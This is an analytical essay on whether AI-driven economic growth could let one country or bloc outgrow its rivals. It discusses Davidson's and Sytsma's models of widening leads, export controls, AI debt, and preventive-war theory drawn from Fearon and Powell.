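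Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had not changed after 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity. The estimate is shaky because they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research, a method they call "heroic," to identify which tasks machines had taken over each year.

The reply is that weak links limit how much growth a given amount of automation can bring, but not how quickly automation happens. If machines took over 90% of the work in twenty years, at almost no cost, the economy in the example would grow by about 12% a year even if the last tenth of the work stayed unchanged. Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones largely because he expects automation to come much sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the dispute to weak links. AGI alone would not settle the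 dispute, because AGI, as defined here, does cognitive work, and plumbing, nursing and construction would remain weak links until robots could do them too.

Construction takes time even when the technology is ready. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey pointed out that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. The AI boom is already facing shortages. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* says that businesses in parts of the United States can't find construction workers, and that computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13% in the third quarter of 2026.

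MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that machines able to replace people in factories and on building sites could build more machines, which would make industry grow explosively. That would end the shortage of workers, but concrete would still take time to set and mines would still take time to open. An economy can't double every three years if its power stations take five years to build, unless it also learns to build them faster or uses energy sources it can install quickly. These delays make 30% growth by 2040 hard to believe, but they are a much weaker objection to 30% growth by 2060. Construction also affects which countries gain, and China already generates twice as much electricity as the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

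Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that slow-moving institutions limit how fast AI changes the economy. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, adopting those products, and reorganising work around them. In their view, the last two happen only as fast as people and organisations can change, and safety rules slow them further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a guide to the essay later that year, they wrote that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable, and stressed that AI's benefits and risks come when people deploy it rather than when they develop it.

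Optimists reply that AI can do some of the adapting itself. A company that lacks engineers could ask an AI system to connect its old databases, and a new company could organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. Governments can also force faster change, as Britain did with aircraft production in the First World War. The optimists may be right, but the European firms surveyed in late 2025 still named a lack of AI skills as the main barrier to using AI more. And a rival company can't easily replace a court, a hospital regulator or a tax office, so I expect Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to hold longest for those institutions.

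### Capability and use

AI's abilities are growing much faster than its use. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length doubled about every seven months over six years, according to the March 2025 study that the Council of Economic Advisers cites. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though later estimates are closer to four months. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

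If the length of task that AI can do doubled every four months, it would quadruple in eight. The share of American firms using AI rose by about a fifth over eight months, from 18% to 22%. These growth rates aren't directly comparable, because a model that can do a task four times as long isn't four times as useful. But a forecast of national output that simply extrapolates METR's trend in task length will almost certainly be too high.

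Using AI widely matters more than developing it for wealth, and for the power that comes from wealth. The Council on Foreign Relations treats developing AI and deploying it as fairly independent sources of advantage, much as Ding does for earlier technologies. It cites Microsoft figures for late 2025, in which the United Arab Emirates and Singapore had some of the highest rates of AI use and the United States ranked 24th. Both countries are too small to become great powers soon, but a large country that used AI as widely as Singapore could gain more from American models than the United States does.

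AI capability matters more when a small organisation can use it without waiting for the rest of the economy, as in cyberattacks or when an AI company uses its own models to build better ones. Jones notes that weak links limit production but help attackers, because damaging one link can break a whole chain. An AI system that is superhuman only at software could raise output very little and still do great harm to a financial system.

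## Would a country's lead in AI fade or grow?

Even explosive growth shifts power between states only if some grow faster than others and stay ahead. Leads in earlier technologies usually eroded, though often over decades. How long a shift in power from AI lasted would depend on whether leads in AI also eroded or instead widened.

### Why earlier leads eroded

In the late eighteenth century, Britain tried to protect its lead in cotton by banning exports of textile machinery and barring skilled workers from emigrating. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, left anyway in 1789 and rebuilt the machines in Rhode Island, largely from memory. Parliament dropped the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843, and British firms then sold the machines abroad openly. One of them, Platt Brothers of Oldham, supplied spinning machines to Japan's new mills, and by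 the mid-1930s Japan exported more cotton cloth than Britain.

Latecomers also had lower costs. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that a country that industrialises late can start with the newest machines, without paying for the failed experiments that led to them. Latecomers can copy several methods at once, which helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States for decades. But copying still takes engineers, as Ding's history shows, and many poor countries have never caught up.

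Skilled people still carry technology between countries, but in AI they currently help the leader. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. If many of those researchers went home, the American lead would shrink.

### A fixed lag in a faster economy

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, explains in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) how a lead can widen even if the follower never falls further behind in time. Suppose the follower's economy does everything the leader's does, one year later. When both grow by 3% a year, the leader is 3% larger. If growth speeds up to 100% a year, the leader becomes twice as large, although the follower is still exactly one year behind. With a growth rate of g and a lag of T years,

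leader's output / follower's output = (1 + g)^T

| Annual growth | Six-month lag | One-year lag | 14-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 1.14 | 1.30 | 39 |
| 41% (doubling every two years) | 1.19 | 1.41 | 128 |
| 100% | 1.41 | 2.00 | 16,384 |

The ratio rises only while growth is accelerating. At a steady 100% annual growth, a leader with a one-year lead stays twice as large as the follower. The 14-year column comes from Davidson's example, in which the leader starts out 50% larger, a lead of about 14 years at 3% growth. Once both economies double every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader produces more than 99% of their combined output.

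In the version of the argument that Davidson graphs, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

g = k × Y

Here k is a constant and Y is output. An economy twice as large grows twice as fast, so the largest eventually produces almost everything. This requires explosive growth, which most economists do not expect. If it happened, the largest economy might gain a decisive strategic advantage without having to attack anyone. Nick Bostrom uses this term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

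### What the leader would have to do

Davidson's simplest version assumes that countries do not trade. If the United States, with about 25% of world output, cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, the other 75% would form the larger economy and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, to outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce most of the world's output on its own. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's combined. If that ratio rose eightfold, as Britain's roughly did, the United States would produce about 70% of world output. The comparison is weak because Britain started very small, took four centuries, and gained partly because its population grew faster than the world's.

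The United States could reach a majority sooner with allies. Davidson's figures are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. These add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Canada left.

The bloc would also have to manage without its rivals' goods, and no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere by two-thirds. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and at explosive growth rates it would recover quickly. He thinks a gradual separation in which the leader's output never falls is more likely. But a government would have to accept slower growth before it could be sure of explosive growth.

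Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, a single published graph of its performance made similar systems much easier to build. To prevent copying, the American government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad. That would make the United States poorer than it could have been, but raise its share of world output. Davidson thinks a government is most likely to do this if a small group has seized power, or if the United States and its allies want to outgrow authoritarian states.

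Without such an effort, he expects technology to spread widely, because AI is most useful in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. German workers might build robots in existing German factories with guidance from American AI systems. If several American companies competed to provide that guidance, the German manufacturers could keep most of the profits. Robots that can build more robots would also start out in Germany, and so would the robots they build.

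A bloc that outgrew everyone else might also worry that some of its members would then outgrow the rest. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. Claiming the solar system's resources, as in MacAskill's scenario, could then make the lead last. Otherwise, other countries would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology.

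### Could followers copy fast enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used the conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover, thinks copying would be harder than Davidson suggests. People leak secrets, spy and take products apart at a human pace. If the leader's AI makes technology advance a hundred times faster than usual, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress, and a copied product is obsolete before its copiers can sell it. There would also be fewer secrets to steal from people once AI systems did the research.

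Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, so copying would also speed up. He added that copying is easier than inventing because the copier starts with clues. But he accepted that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster and much more cleverly. Followers with older AI might then be too slow to catch up.

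The remaining disagreement is about how fast the leader can build factories. Improvements in AI software must eventually slow down, and followers will then get AI about as good as the leader's. By that time, the leader needs to have more than half of the world's productive capital. Suppose it starts with a quarter and has a six-month lead, during which other countries' capital doesn't grow. If the leader's capital doubles once a year, it ends with 32% of the world's total. If it doubles every month, it ends with about 96%. Davidson estimates a doubling time of around a year just after AGI, which would make a six-month lead far too short, though he thinks the doubling time could become much shorter.

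Companies such as ASML could also bargain. If the leader offered ASML a bad deal, ASML could wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo replies that a superhuman AI could hire away ASML's staff or pay its suppliers to work for someone else. Davidson thinks that would still take many months, because ASML's machines incorporate years of its suppliers' output.

Sam Winter-Levy put his argument about nuclear deterrence to Davidson. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked it, but thought that a country with an economy so far ahead would eventually find a way to stop its rivals from retaliating.

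### A model of two competing blocs

Davidson's argument depends on growth becoming explosive. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) examines when economic feedback would widen a temporary lead in AGI, with or without an intelligence explosion. He calls the lead a decisive economic advantage once the follower's feasible policies can no longer restore the balance. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it need not let the leader coerce anyone.

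The model tracks four gaps between a leader and a follower. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means they are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much.

- Δx is the gap in technology, meaning how productive each unit of work is.
- Δz is the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI work each economy uses.
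- Δh is the gap in hardware, such as chips, data centres and electricity.
- Δk is the gap in other capital, such as factories and machines.

Together, technology, deployment and capital determine the gap in income per person, Δy:

Δy = 0.3 × Δk + 0.7 × (Δx + Δz)

The first three gaps change each year as follows:

change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × (Δz or Δh, whichever is smaller)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh, if positive)

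change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

In words, the technology gap grows when the leader learns from using AI more widely (β). Better technology then encourages wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If the leader's deployment gets too far ahead of its hardware, the shortage holds deployment back (τ). Each λ shows how a gap changes on its own. The gap closes if λ is negative, for example through copying, and widens if λ is positive. The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts from 3 to 24 months and then fades.

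With fast capital, investment adjusts immediately to productivity, so Δk equals Δx + Δz when hardware is ample. With slow capital, the capital gap moves 7% to 12% of the remaining distance towards the income gap each year.

### When the gap closes

With ample hardware and fast capital, a lead fades after the head start ends only if two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ

The second condition is that the forces closing the gap outweigh the feedback between technology and deployment. A technology gap of 1 supports a deployment gap of ρ divided by the size of λz, which in turn supports a technology gap of β divided by the size of λx for each unit of deployment gap. One pass through this loop therefore multiplies the original gap by βρ / (λx × λz), and the gap shrinks only if this factor is below 1.

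Sytsma illustrates this with several scenarios. In the "scaling wall", λx and λz are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The closing forces multiply to 0.0625 and the feedback terms, β and ρ, multiply to 0.005, so each trip leaves 8% of the gap and the lead fades. In the "development flywheel", λx and λz are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The closing forces multiply to 0.04 and the feedback terms to 0.81, so each trip makes the gap about 20 times larger. The lead grows even though technology spreads to the follower quickly.

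Scarce hardware changes the second condition, because the leader can learn only from the AI it has the hardware to run. With fast capital, the gap now closes only if

λx × (λh + μ) > β × μ

Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario shows that scarce hardware can help the follower. All three λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With ample hardware the gap would widen, since 0.0225 is less than 0.08. With scarce hardware it would close, since 0.015 is more than 0.01, but so slowly that half of it would remain after about 30 years. Scarce hardware does not close the gap in the flywheel scenario, where the leader's income pays for enough new hardware to keep the feedback going.

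Slow capital delays the effect of a technology lead on income. With ample hardware, it can't turn a widening gap into a closing one.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time simulating 20 years with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the gap tended to close, widened but stayed below 100-fold, or reached 100-fold. The last column counts only the runs in which the gap widened.

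| Head start | Capital | Closes | Widens, below 100-fold | Reaches 100-fold | Reaches 100-fold, if it widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 | 66.2 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 | 57.6 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 | 71.3 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 | 57.0 |
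| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 | 79.1 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 | 72.2 |

The lead tended to close in about a fifth of runs, however long the head start. A longer head start or faster capital mainly made the lead grow more in the runs where it widened. Starting from equality, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open a 100-fold gap in 20 years.

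Of the 2,024 runs that reached 100-fold, 1,942 had a positive λx, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. These runs took about ten years on average. In another 80, the main cause was income from AI paying for more hardware. Only two came from the feedback loop between technology and deployment alone, because a shortage of hardware usually limited deployment.

In this model, extreme dominance can therefore occur without an intelligence explosion, but 96% of the cases involved one. In the runs where the gap widened without reaching 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's, which is hardly decisive.

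### How much the assumptions decide

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He draws λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so it is positive in 62.5% of draws. λz is always negative, so when λx is positive, λx × λz is negative and can't exceed βρ. Every one of those runs therefore diverges when hardware is ample, and they also diverge when it is scarce.

Even when λx is negative, the parameter ranges favour divergence. The strongest gap-closing values allowed are −0.30 for λx and −0.36 for λz, whose product is 0.108. But β and ρ are each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so their product exceeds 0.108 in about 65% of draws. If hardware were always ample, at least 87% of all runs would diverge. The actual figure is about 79%, presumably because scarce hardware closes the gap in some runs. Sytsma acknowledges that there is no evidence on how large β and ρ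 would be.

Readers with a different view of λx can adjust his results. Roughly 2,500 of the runs should have had a positive λx, meaning that technology reinforces itself, and about 78% of these reached a 100-fold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, only about 5% did, and more than half ended with the gap closing. Someone who gives self-reinforcing technology a 10% chance, and accepts everything else in the model, should therefore expect a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time instead of half.

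The upper limit for λx is also doubtful. It comes from an estimate by Daniel Eth and Davidson that fully automating AI research would make software improve three to six times as fast. Sytsma assumes that the speed-up is fourfold, that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the leader's advantage survives copying. This gives 0.53 a year, which he rounds to 0.5. But 0.53 is a fixed amount added to the gap each year, whereas a λx of 0.5 makes the gap grow each year in proportion to its size. The model therefore understates the estimated effect for small leads and greatly overstates it for large ones.

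In the equations, a gap can widen without limit. In the flywheel scenario with ample hardware, the logarithm of the gap roughly doubles each year, so a 100-fold lead would become roughly a 10,000-fold lead a year later. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers found it easier to catch up from further behind, the gap would stop growing at some large but finite size.

The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, which removes Jones and Tonetti's weak links. In an appendix, Sytsma lets AI and people be imperfect substitutes, and finds that extra AI raises output less while people still do much of the work. This effect disappears as AI use grows, so he concludes that decisive advantage remains possible. But his formula covers only cases where AI and people can replace each other fairly easily. If some tasks still need people and hold back the rest, the benefit of extra AI falls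 towards zero as AI use grows. A leader could then have far more AI than its rival but only slightly more output.

### How far behind are the followers?

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model that anyone could download. Davidson describes R1 as copying American training techniques and improving on them. The four-month gap was unusually short, since Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. AISI's estimate for open-weight models in cyber tests is similar, at 6 to 10 months. It covers many of the same models, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models.

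A constant lag in time can still mean a growing gap in ability. When the length of the tasks AI could do doubled every seven months, a seven-month lead meant the leader's models could do tasks twice as long. With a doubling every four months, the same lead means tasks about 3.4 times as long. This is Davidson's argument applied to AI capability, where the acceleration has already happened. The acceleration has not yet appeared in national output, which depends on how widely countries use AI.

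The gap in compute is much larger. Segal puts China's share at 15% in May 2025 and the United States' at about three-quarters. Chinese developers have stayed within about a year of the leaders with perhaps a fifth of the US compute, which suggests that copying works well for building models. It is weaker evidence about using them, because a country that has copied a training method still needs chips every day to run AI in its offices, factories and armed forces.

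Middle-sized powers such as India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to specialise in one part of AI production, such as energy or chips, so they depend less on the United States and China. They also hope that using AI widely will matter as much as inventing it.

### Can export controls keep a lead?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Its policy has since shown the conflict Davidson describes between keeping a lead and making money. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips, which earlier rules had kept out of China, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) still lists whether to restrict China's access to chips, and how to regulate increasingly capable Chinese open-source models, among the decisions facing Washington.

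Chip controls can slow the spread of hardware, but they don't stop a country that is behind from learning published methods or using models that others release. Britain's ban on exporting machinery had a similar weakness, since it didn't stop people like Slater from taking their knowledge abroad. However, a modern chip factory is much harder to copy than a spinning machine, so chip controls could stay effective for longer.

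Sytsma simulated two policies that resemble export controls, except that the follower uses them to slow the leader. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's hardware and slows its technology. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. The table covers the runs that would have reached a 100-fold gap without the policy, and shows the percentage that avoided it with the policy.

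| Policy | Self-reinforcing technology? | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Yes | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Ecosystem containment | Yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Full-stack denial | No | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | No | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

Where medium denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by about 0.9 years with self-reinforcing technology and 4.9 years without it. The results with self-reinforcing technology are poor mostly because the policy is small. It subtracts 0.04 from λx, which ranges up to 0.50, so λx becomes negative only if it started below 0.04. The better results without self-reinforcing technology come from only about 80 runs.

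Sytsma's results only partly support his conclusion that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. When the technology is self-reinforcing, acting early raises the success rate of strong denial from about 12% to about 25%. When it isn't, strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points, while moving from weak to strong denial triples the success rate.

The closest real example of this experiment is China's decision in April 2025 to restrict exports of several rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons need. It shows that a country behind in AI can still control something the leader needs. American chip controls are the reverse, because the leader is restricting the follower.

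### Is AI speeding up its own research?

A positive λx would require the feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. AI could do all of the research without causing an intelligence explosion, because improvements also become harder to find. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of total research effort makes AI software more than twice as good. Otherwise it slows down again.

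AI has begun to help with AI research. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for designing algorithms, had sped up one important calculation in training the company's Gemini models by 23%. That cut total training time by 1%, because the calculation was a small part of the work. Similarly, the amount of code AI writes can overstate how much it speeds up research. A company whose models wrote all of its code would still have to wait for experiments to run, and experiments need compute.

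Epoch AI's capability index has risen faster since April 2024. A feedback loop could explain this, but so could the rapid growth in spending and the arrival of reasoning models like o1. None of this evidence shows that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

A national lead grows only if the loop also helps the leader more than its followers. If Chinese researchers can use models that are seven months old, or buy access to the newest American ones, AI speeds up their research too. An intelligence explosion inside one company would be much more dangerous for its rivals if the company kept its best models to itself than if it sold them as products.

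### Who can afford to stay ahead?

Staying ahead also costs money. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* considers how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose geopolitical power as AGI develops. Cost is one possible reason for a loss, because a lead that costs more to maintain than it earns could end even if no rival catches up on its own.

In a *Foreign Affairs* essay summarised in Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt compare the United States and China to empires, because control of AI models, chips and capital gives both countries influence over science and innovation elsewhere. Software used to be cheap to copy on abundant chips, but advanced AI needs scarce energy, minerals and capital. A few American and Chinese companies get most of the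 benefit, while countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Indonesia supply minerals.

One essay argues that empires more often fail from the cost of defending what they hold than from an enemy's attack. Britain had to sell imperial assets after 1945 because of its debts from two world wars. The essay predicts that AI empires will go through the same cycle of expansion and overstretch much faster. According to a Bulgarian summary, *Войната за AI могъщество*, it concludes that being able to pay for a long race may matter more than reaching AGI first. The United States has deeper capital markets, allies and the dollar, while China has cheap energy, industrial scale and state funding. Both also gain influence when other countries depend on their models, chips and cloud services.

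The argument applies Kennedy's idea of imperial overstretch to AI, but the historical examples fit unevenly. Britain's debts came mostly from fighting wars, not from a technology race. Another of the essay's examples, the battleship *Dreadnought*, made Britain's existing battle fleet obsolete in 1906 and gave Germany a chance to compete. But Britain then outbuilt Germany and still had the larger fleet in 1914. This suggests that a leader whose own invention erases its accumulated advantage can still keep its lead if it can afford to build again.

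Companies involved in the AI boom, including technology firms, chipmakers and American power utilities, have borrowed nearly $850 billion in 2026, about four times what they borrowed in 2023, according to Enikos.gr's *Τα γιγαντιαία χρέη της βιομηχανίας Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης προκαλούν εκνευρισμό στους επενδυτές*. Of ten listed companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, only two make a profit. In *لماذا بدأت «حفلة الديون» الأمريكية تثير القلق حقاً؟*, the investor Ruchir Sharma estimates this year's revenue from AI use at about $200 billion, against more than $1 trillion of spending on data centres and other infrastructure. He notes that interest on American government debt has passed 3% of GDP, and fears that higher interest rates could end the boom.

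In Sytsma's hardware loop, income from AI pays for more hardware, but at present lenders and companies' other businesses pay for much of the hardware. If interest rates rose or investors lost patience, the United States could lose part of its advantage in compute before AI earned enough to replace the borrowed money.

A financial crash would not by itself give China the lead in AI. Companies owe most of the AI debt, so their lenders and shareholders would lose money first, and other firms could buy the data centres cheaply. After the railway crashes of the nineteenth century, new owners kept using the track for decades. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a rival that kept buying them would overtake the leader in compute unless the leader soon started buying again.

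## Does an AI race make war between great powers more likely?

A country that expects a rival to pull far ahead in AI may decide to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Whether it does depends on how quickly and how far the balance of power will shift. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard account of why such wars happen, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) generalizes it.

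War is hard to explain because it is wasteful. Two governments that agree on each side's chances of winning could divide what they are disputing according to those odds and avoid the losses of a war. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to do this. They may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, because each has reasons to bluff. Or a deal may depend on a promise that one side will later want to break, and no world government exists to enforce it. This second reason, called the commitment problem, can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other.

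### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. They can fight in either period. The winner keeps the whole prize from then on, and war costs each side 0.1. One of the states is declining. It has an 80% chance of winning now, so fighting now is worth

2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5

Its rival can try to buy it off, and the most the rival can offer in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the rival will be stronger and won't accept less than it could get by fighting. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning has fallen to 20% by then. The rival could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it will leave the declining state at most 0.3. Waiting is therefore worth at most

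1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3

This is less than 1.5, so the declining state attacks. If its chance of winning will fall only to 70%, waiting can be worth as much as 1 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.8, so peace is possible.

The table shows how much the declining state could get by waiting if its rival gives up the whole prize in the first period. The lower figures are for the case where the rival then concedes as little as it can in the second period.

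| Chance of winning next period | Value of waiting | Value of fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.5 | Attack |
| 50% | 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.5 | Depends on how hard the rival bargains |
| 70% | 1.6 to 1.8 | 1.5 | Peace possible |

Both sides lose by fighting in the 20% case. If they agreed to give the declining state 0.8 in each period, it would get 1.6 in total and its rival would get 0.4, more than the 0.3 the rival can expect from war. But the rival would break the agreement in the second period, when it would get only 0.2 by keeping it and could get 0.7 by fighting. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept it, but both know the guarantee would be worthless.

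Powell's general condition is met when the amount the rising state could secure by fighting grows more in one period than the two sides save by staying at peace. No promise that the rising state can keep will then be enough to prevent war. In the 20% case, the rising state could secure 0.3 by fighting now and 0.7 by fighting in the next period, a gain of 0.4, while peace saves only 0.2.

A ten-year version separates the effect of a power shift's speed from the effect of its size. The declining state's chance of winning again falls from 80% to 20%, and each side loses 0.5 by fighting, the same share of the total prize as before. If the whole fall comes after the first year, fighting at once is worth 7.5 to the declining state and waiting is worth at most 3.3. If the fall is spread evenly over the ten years, waiting can be worth 7.7, so peace is possible. The declining state can take most of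 the prize in the early years, while its rival is still too weak to object, and little remains to fight over once the rival is strong. Real rivalries don't stop after ten years, but leaders usually care less about distant losses than near ones, which has a similar effect.

A shift in power can pass peacefully over decades when the same shift over a few years would lead to war. The United States overtook Britain gradually and without a war, though the two countries also had less to fight about than Britain and Germany did. If AI shifted as much power in five years as industrialisation did in fifty, war would be more likely even if the final balance of power were the same.

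### What a declining state is afraid of

In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. People often assume instead that it expects its rival to attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even if Russia never invaded, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody would have believed it. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the fear made them more willing to risk war.

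The same reasoning could apply to AI even if no one planned a conquest. Chinese leaders would only have to think that superintelligence would later let the United States force them to accept its terms on Taiwan or trade, even if they did not expect an invasion.

Powell shows that two other dangers work in the same way. One is the advantage of striking first. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. If two states are dividing a prize and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of its value by fighting, no peaceful division will hold once attacking first, rather than being attacked first, raises a state's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. AI could create such an advantage if a surprise cyberattack worked very well once and badly afterwards. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on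 their own, because states have lived with them for years. But these advantages leave fewer deals that both sides would keep, which makes other disagreements more dangerous.

The other danger comes from bargaining over something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights. A government may refuse a small concession because it would have to make the next one from a weaker position. In Powell's version of the model, this leads to war only if a single concession greatly changes the balance of power. Advanced chips are a source of power, but a government can allow sales in small batches and stop if it regrets them. Control of Taiwan's chip factories, however, would pass all at once.

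### How much nuclear weapons help

Nuclear weapons make war far more damaging, and these calculations depend heavily on that damage. In the two-period example, the fall from 80% to 20% forces a war only if the damage from fighting is less than 0.2 for each side. If the damage is greater, there is a deal that both would keep. The United States and China would each lose more in a full nuclear war than almost anything they could win from the other, and this is the best reason to expect them to get through even a rapid shift in power without one.

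Nuclear deterrence holds only while each side can retaliate. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI will probably not take away that ability, but governments may be less sure. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that expected to lose its weapons in a first strike might automate its warning systems or let local commanders launch without further orders. Either step would protect its deterrent but make an accidental war more likely.

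Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that AI could provoke a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. A strike might not destroy a rival's AI programme. It is also hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

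AI also makes states more likely to misjudge their enemies, which is Fearon's other cause of war. Governments can count a rival's missile silos by satellite, but they have no reliable way to measure how much a better AI model adds to its army. Rendall and colleagues add that a government could enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. Each side might then expect to win. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both causes, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war shortly before one state builds superintelligence.

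### A shift that rivals can only half see

In Fearon's model of preventive war, power shifts whether or not anyone wants it to. *Known Unknowns* (Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, 2014) looks at shifts that a government causes deliberately, for example by building nuclear weapons. If its rival is sure to notice in time and would gain by attacking, the government has no reason to try. If the expected shift is too small to be worth a war, the government can go ahead without being attacked. War becomes likely when the shift would be large but the evidence is poor, because the government may hope to escape notice and its rival may attack on suspicion alone. The paper applies this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

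A rival would know roughly how much computing power a country has for AI, but much less about what the country is getting from it. Satellites can find a large data centre because it needs so much power and cooling. But the same building can train a customer-service model or a military one, and a new algorithm that doubles the value of its chips can't be seen from outside. Software breakthroughs would also cause the fastest shifts in power, because nobody has to build anything first.

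### Do arms races lead to war?

The classic evidence is *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace 1979), a study of 99 disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. For each dispute, it multiplied the rates at which the two sides' military spending had been growing beforehand, so a high score meant that both were arming quickly. By this measure, 28 of the disputes followed an arms race, and 23 of those became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

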